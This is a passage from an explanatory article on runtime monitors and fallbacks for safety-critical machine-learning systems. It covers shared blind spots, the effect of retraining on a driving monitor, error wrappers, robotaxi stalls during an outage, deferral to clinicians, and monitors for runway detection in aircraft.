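The networks miss 320 pedestrians together, 32 times as many as the multiplication predicts. The second network therefore catches only 68% of the first one's misses instead of the predicted 99%. The overlap is this large even though the example assumes that the networks fail independently within darkness and within daylight.

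Training the detector on the model's data can add to their shared blind spots, because the detector may learn the same spurious cues and labelling mistakes. A detector that reads the model's features also can't find a child if those features contain no information about the child.

People can share a model's blind spots. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether camera-trap photographs contained an animal. When participants didn't know the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it misclassified.

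A designer can account for this overlap by measuring the detector on the model's own errors, which gives the 68% in the example. Retraining can still change that figure, because it can change which errors the model makes.

### Retraining changes the errors that remain

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) show in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a safety monitor's test results may not hold after developers retrain the model. Multiplying the retrained model's failure rate by the share of failures the monitor missed in the earlier test can therefore give the wrong rate of undetected failures.

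The researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car. A separate monitor used lidar and conventional software to work out whether the car could still stop before hitting an obstacle. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. They ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

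The table compares the second and fifth versions, the two that crashed least without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor: second, fifth | Crashes prevented: second, fifth | Crashes per km with monitor: second, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 57% | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 54% | 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 75%, 60% | 0.173, 0.204 |
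| Twice as many of both | 0.74, 0.55 | 74%, 60% | 0.192, 0.220 |

The fifth version of the network caused fewer crashes by itself at every level of traffic, but the car crashed more often when that version was combined with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the network caused 26% fewer crashes by itself, but the monitor failed to prevent 40% of them instead of 25%, so the car crashed 18% more often. Further training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent.

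If the monitor had missed the same share of crashes with the fifth version as with the second, the fifth version would have had 0.107 crashes per kilometre with the monitor in place, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174. The monitor used no machine learning and a different sensor from the network's, so separate designs don't prevent this problem.

The study used a single training run and a car that crashed every few kilometres, so Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as evidence of how common it is. The test also left out any crashes the monitor might cause. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds, and braking suddenly in response could cause a rear-end collision on a real road. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training the network on the monitor's alarms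 would make the problem worse, which seems plausible because such training would target exactly the errors the monitor can detect.

They conclude that developers need to test the model and monitor together after every change to the model. Developers can reuse their labelled inputs, but a better model makes fewer errors on them, which leaves fewer errors for testing the monitor. Suppose a monitor caught all 299 errors in a test, and retraining then removes 60% of those errors. Even if the monitor catches all of the remaining 120, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection probability falls from 99% to 97.5%.

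### From a wrong output to a missing one

Safety engineers call a missing output an omission failure. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, argue that omissions are easier to handle than wrong outputs because the rest of the system can easily detect a missing output. Their safety wrapper, SPROUT, turns a finished classifier's suspected errors into omissions. It calculates nine kinds of uncertainty measure, and a random forest uses them to decide whether to pass the output on. They trained this forest on the results of eight classifiers on 29 data sets and tested it on four others.

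With SPROUT, the errors it missed always made up less than 10% of all outputs, while some classifiers had error rates of up to 40% without it. The best result was for logistic regression on SDN20, a collection of network-traffic records. The classifier got 22.63% of the records wrong, and SPROUT withheld 22.64% of its outputs, including every error. SPROUT did worse with a decision tree on another network data set. It caught about half of the errors, but 40% of the outputs it withheld were correct, and the share of inputs with a correct output fell from 85.2% to 80.2%.

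SPROUT's success with logistic regression may depend heavily on the other classifiers inside the wrapper. By a standard measure of importance, the features that compare the output with those classifiers' predictions, or check whether the classifiers agree with one another, account for 87% of the forest's decisions, while MSP accounts for 3%. If a stronger classifier inside the wrapper can reveal nearly all of a weaker one's errors, the designer might do better to use the stronger one directly. The wrapper's classifiers are also trained on the same data as the classifier they check, so they may make the same mistakes.

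Zoppi and colleagues say that the surrounding system can easily manage omissions, but they don't test this. If errors matter equally whether the model or the fallback makes them, a fallback helps only if it is wrong less often on the rejected inputs than the model was. In the first section's example, the model was wrong on 350 of the 1,000 rejected inputs. A fallback that gets 100 of those 1,000 wrong reduces total errors from 500 to 250, but one that gets 350 wrong leaves the total at 500.

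### Stopping, slowing down or using a second model

Stopping is a poor fallback when a stationary machine is a hazard. In December 2025 a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes and says some cars blocked emergency crews. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline.

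Rejections from an error monitor can pile up as these requests did when one cause makes many inputs difficult at once. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 1,200 an hour between them. They can keep up with 1,000 cars that each send one request an hour. If each car sends three, the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour, and a request made at the end of the first hour waits 90 minutes. An average rejection rate doesn't reveal this risk. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures so that they would proceed more decisively, which should reduce the load on staff but also means fewer human checks.

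Another fallback is to continue more cautiously. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) simulates one lorry following another at 60 to 80 km/h. A model estimates how well the leading lorry's tyres grip the road. If the estimate is too low, the leader can brake harder than expected and the follower may be too close.

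Without the model, the follower has to assume that the leader has the best possible grip and stay 14.7 metres behind. Under one rule, the follower uses the model's grip estimate if it is very unlikely to be too low, and otherwise falls back on that worst case. This cut the average distance to 12.6 metres. Under another rule, the follower always uses the estimate but raises it until the risk is acceptable. This cut the distance to 10.6 metres, about twice the reduction achieved by rejecting uncertain estimates. Both results assume that the model's uncertainty is known exactly. When the estimates were very uncertain, neither rule did better than assuming the worst case.

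A second model can also take over after a rejection, but a bad one brings back the unnoticed errors that rejection was meant to prevent. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system for sorting patients by urgency from descriptions in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. An early version used a keyword search when no trained model was available. In a test, the search sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message, so staff would have had no reason to check those patients. The exact rates can't be reproduced. The developers replaced the search with a message telling staff to assess the patient themselves.

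### Handing over to a person

A person who is reliable on ordinary cases may be much less reliable on the cases a model rejects. In the study by Bondi and colleagues, the volunteers who originally labelled the photographs were individually about 96% accurate on a broad set of images. The study's own participants saw 80 images that the model had deferred to people, chosen so that the model was right on half. They were 58.4% accurate when they saw no message from the model.

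Participants' accuracy also depended on the message shown with an image. It rose to 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Seeing the model's prediction made them less accurate on average. When that prediction was wrong and they didn't know that the model had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other conditions. Bondi and colleagues doubt that these effects would be the same for other tasks or for experts.

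The model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. If the participants did as well on those images as on the 80 test images, they would be right on about 60%, so deferring to them would hardly improve accuracy.

A deferral rule should therefore consider where people are better than the model, not only where the model is uncertain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents such a rule, CoDoC, developed for medical scans. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each level of the model's confidence score, then defers to the clinicians where they do better.

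The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC deferred some scans to this process and left the rest to the model. Readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7, while the share of cancers found rose from 67.6% to 68.3% and the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 96.1% to 96.9%. Another setting found 71.0% of cancers but correctly cleared only 95.1% of healthy women. This still met the study's standard for being no worse than the usual process, which allowed a drop of up to five percentage points. Compared with the usual process, this setting would find about 14 more cancers in this group and raise about 250 more false alarms.

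CoDoC also reduced false alarms for three of five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Deferral could barely help the other two. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a very flexible deferral rule directly to the test data, and even that hardly improved on the model alone. Deferring a low-confidence scan to a radiologist helps only if the radiologist would do better on it than the model.

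All of these results use readings that clinicians made before CoDoC was deferring cases to them. In practice, clinicians would see a larger share of difficult scans and would know that the system had deferred them. The study by Bondi and colleagues suggests that this could change their accuracy.

### Three monitors for a runway approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much safety different monitors gain and how many correct outputs they cost. Their detector finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box badly (IoU below 0.7) or drew a false box. They tested three monitors:

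- The conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for.
- The novelty monitor rejects images whose brightness, saturation, detail or amount of edges is unusual compared with the training images.
- The error monitor compares the detector's internal features for each box with those of correct detections.

Safety gain is the share of all images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects, and lost availability is the share that the detector gets right but the monitor rejects. Remaining hazard is the silent-failure rate. The table gives results for 2,212 ordinary test images, with selective risk calculated from the other figures.

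| Monitors | Safety gain | Remaining hazard | Lost availability | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and novelty | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors had similar safety gains, but only the error monitor was clearly better than rejecting images at random. It rejected 20% of errors and 8% of correct outputs, while the conditions monitor rejected 23% of errors and 20% of correct outputs. Adding the error monitor to the other two raised the safety gain by 2.3 percentage points and reduced availability by 3.6. About 39% of the additional images it rejected were errors, twice the error rate among the images that the other two accepted.

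Dario and colleagues call the three monitors complementary because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, but random rejection would have much the same effect. Together, the monitors caught 48% of errors, while three independent random filters with the same detection probabilities would catch about 51%. The monitors also rejected 41% of all images between them, and Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

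A second experiment corrupted the images in five ways, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the conditions monitor had nothing new to detect. The table shows the share of errors and of correct outputs that the other two monitors rejected.

| Images | Error rate | Novelty monitor: errors, correct outputs | Error monitor: errors, correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
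| Ordinary | 20% | 20%, 19% | 20%, 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37%, 41% | 21%, 10% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16%, 22% | 16%, 18% |
| Extreme brightness | 61% | 100%, 100% | 34%, 25% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100%, 100% | 6%, 46% |

The novelty monitor rejected every image in five of the 15 settings, so the error monitor could add nothing. Rejecting everything is reasonable under heavy noise, where most outputs are wrong. Under medium blur, the novelty monitor let most errors through, and adding the error monitor reduced the remaining hazard from 32.7% to 27.5% but also reduced availability by another 8 percentage points.

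Under heavy noise, the error monitor rejected a much larger share of the correct outputs than of the errors. This may be because it examines only the boxes that the detector draws, so it accepts an image if noise keeps the detector from drawing any box. Every test image contains exactly one runway, so a rule that rejects images without a box would catch those errors.
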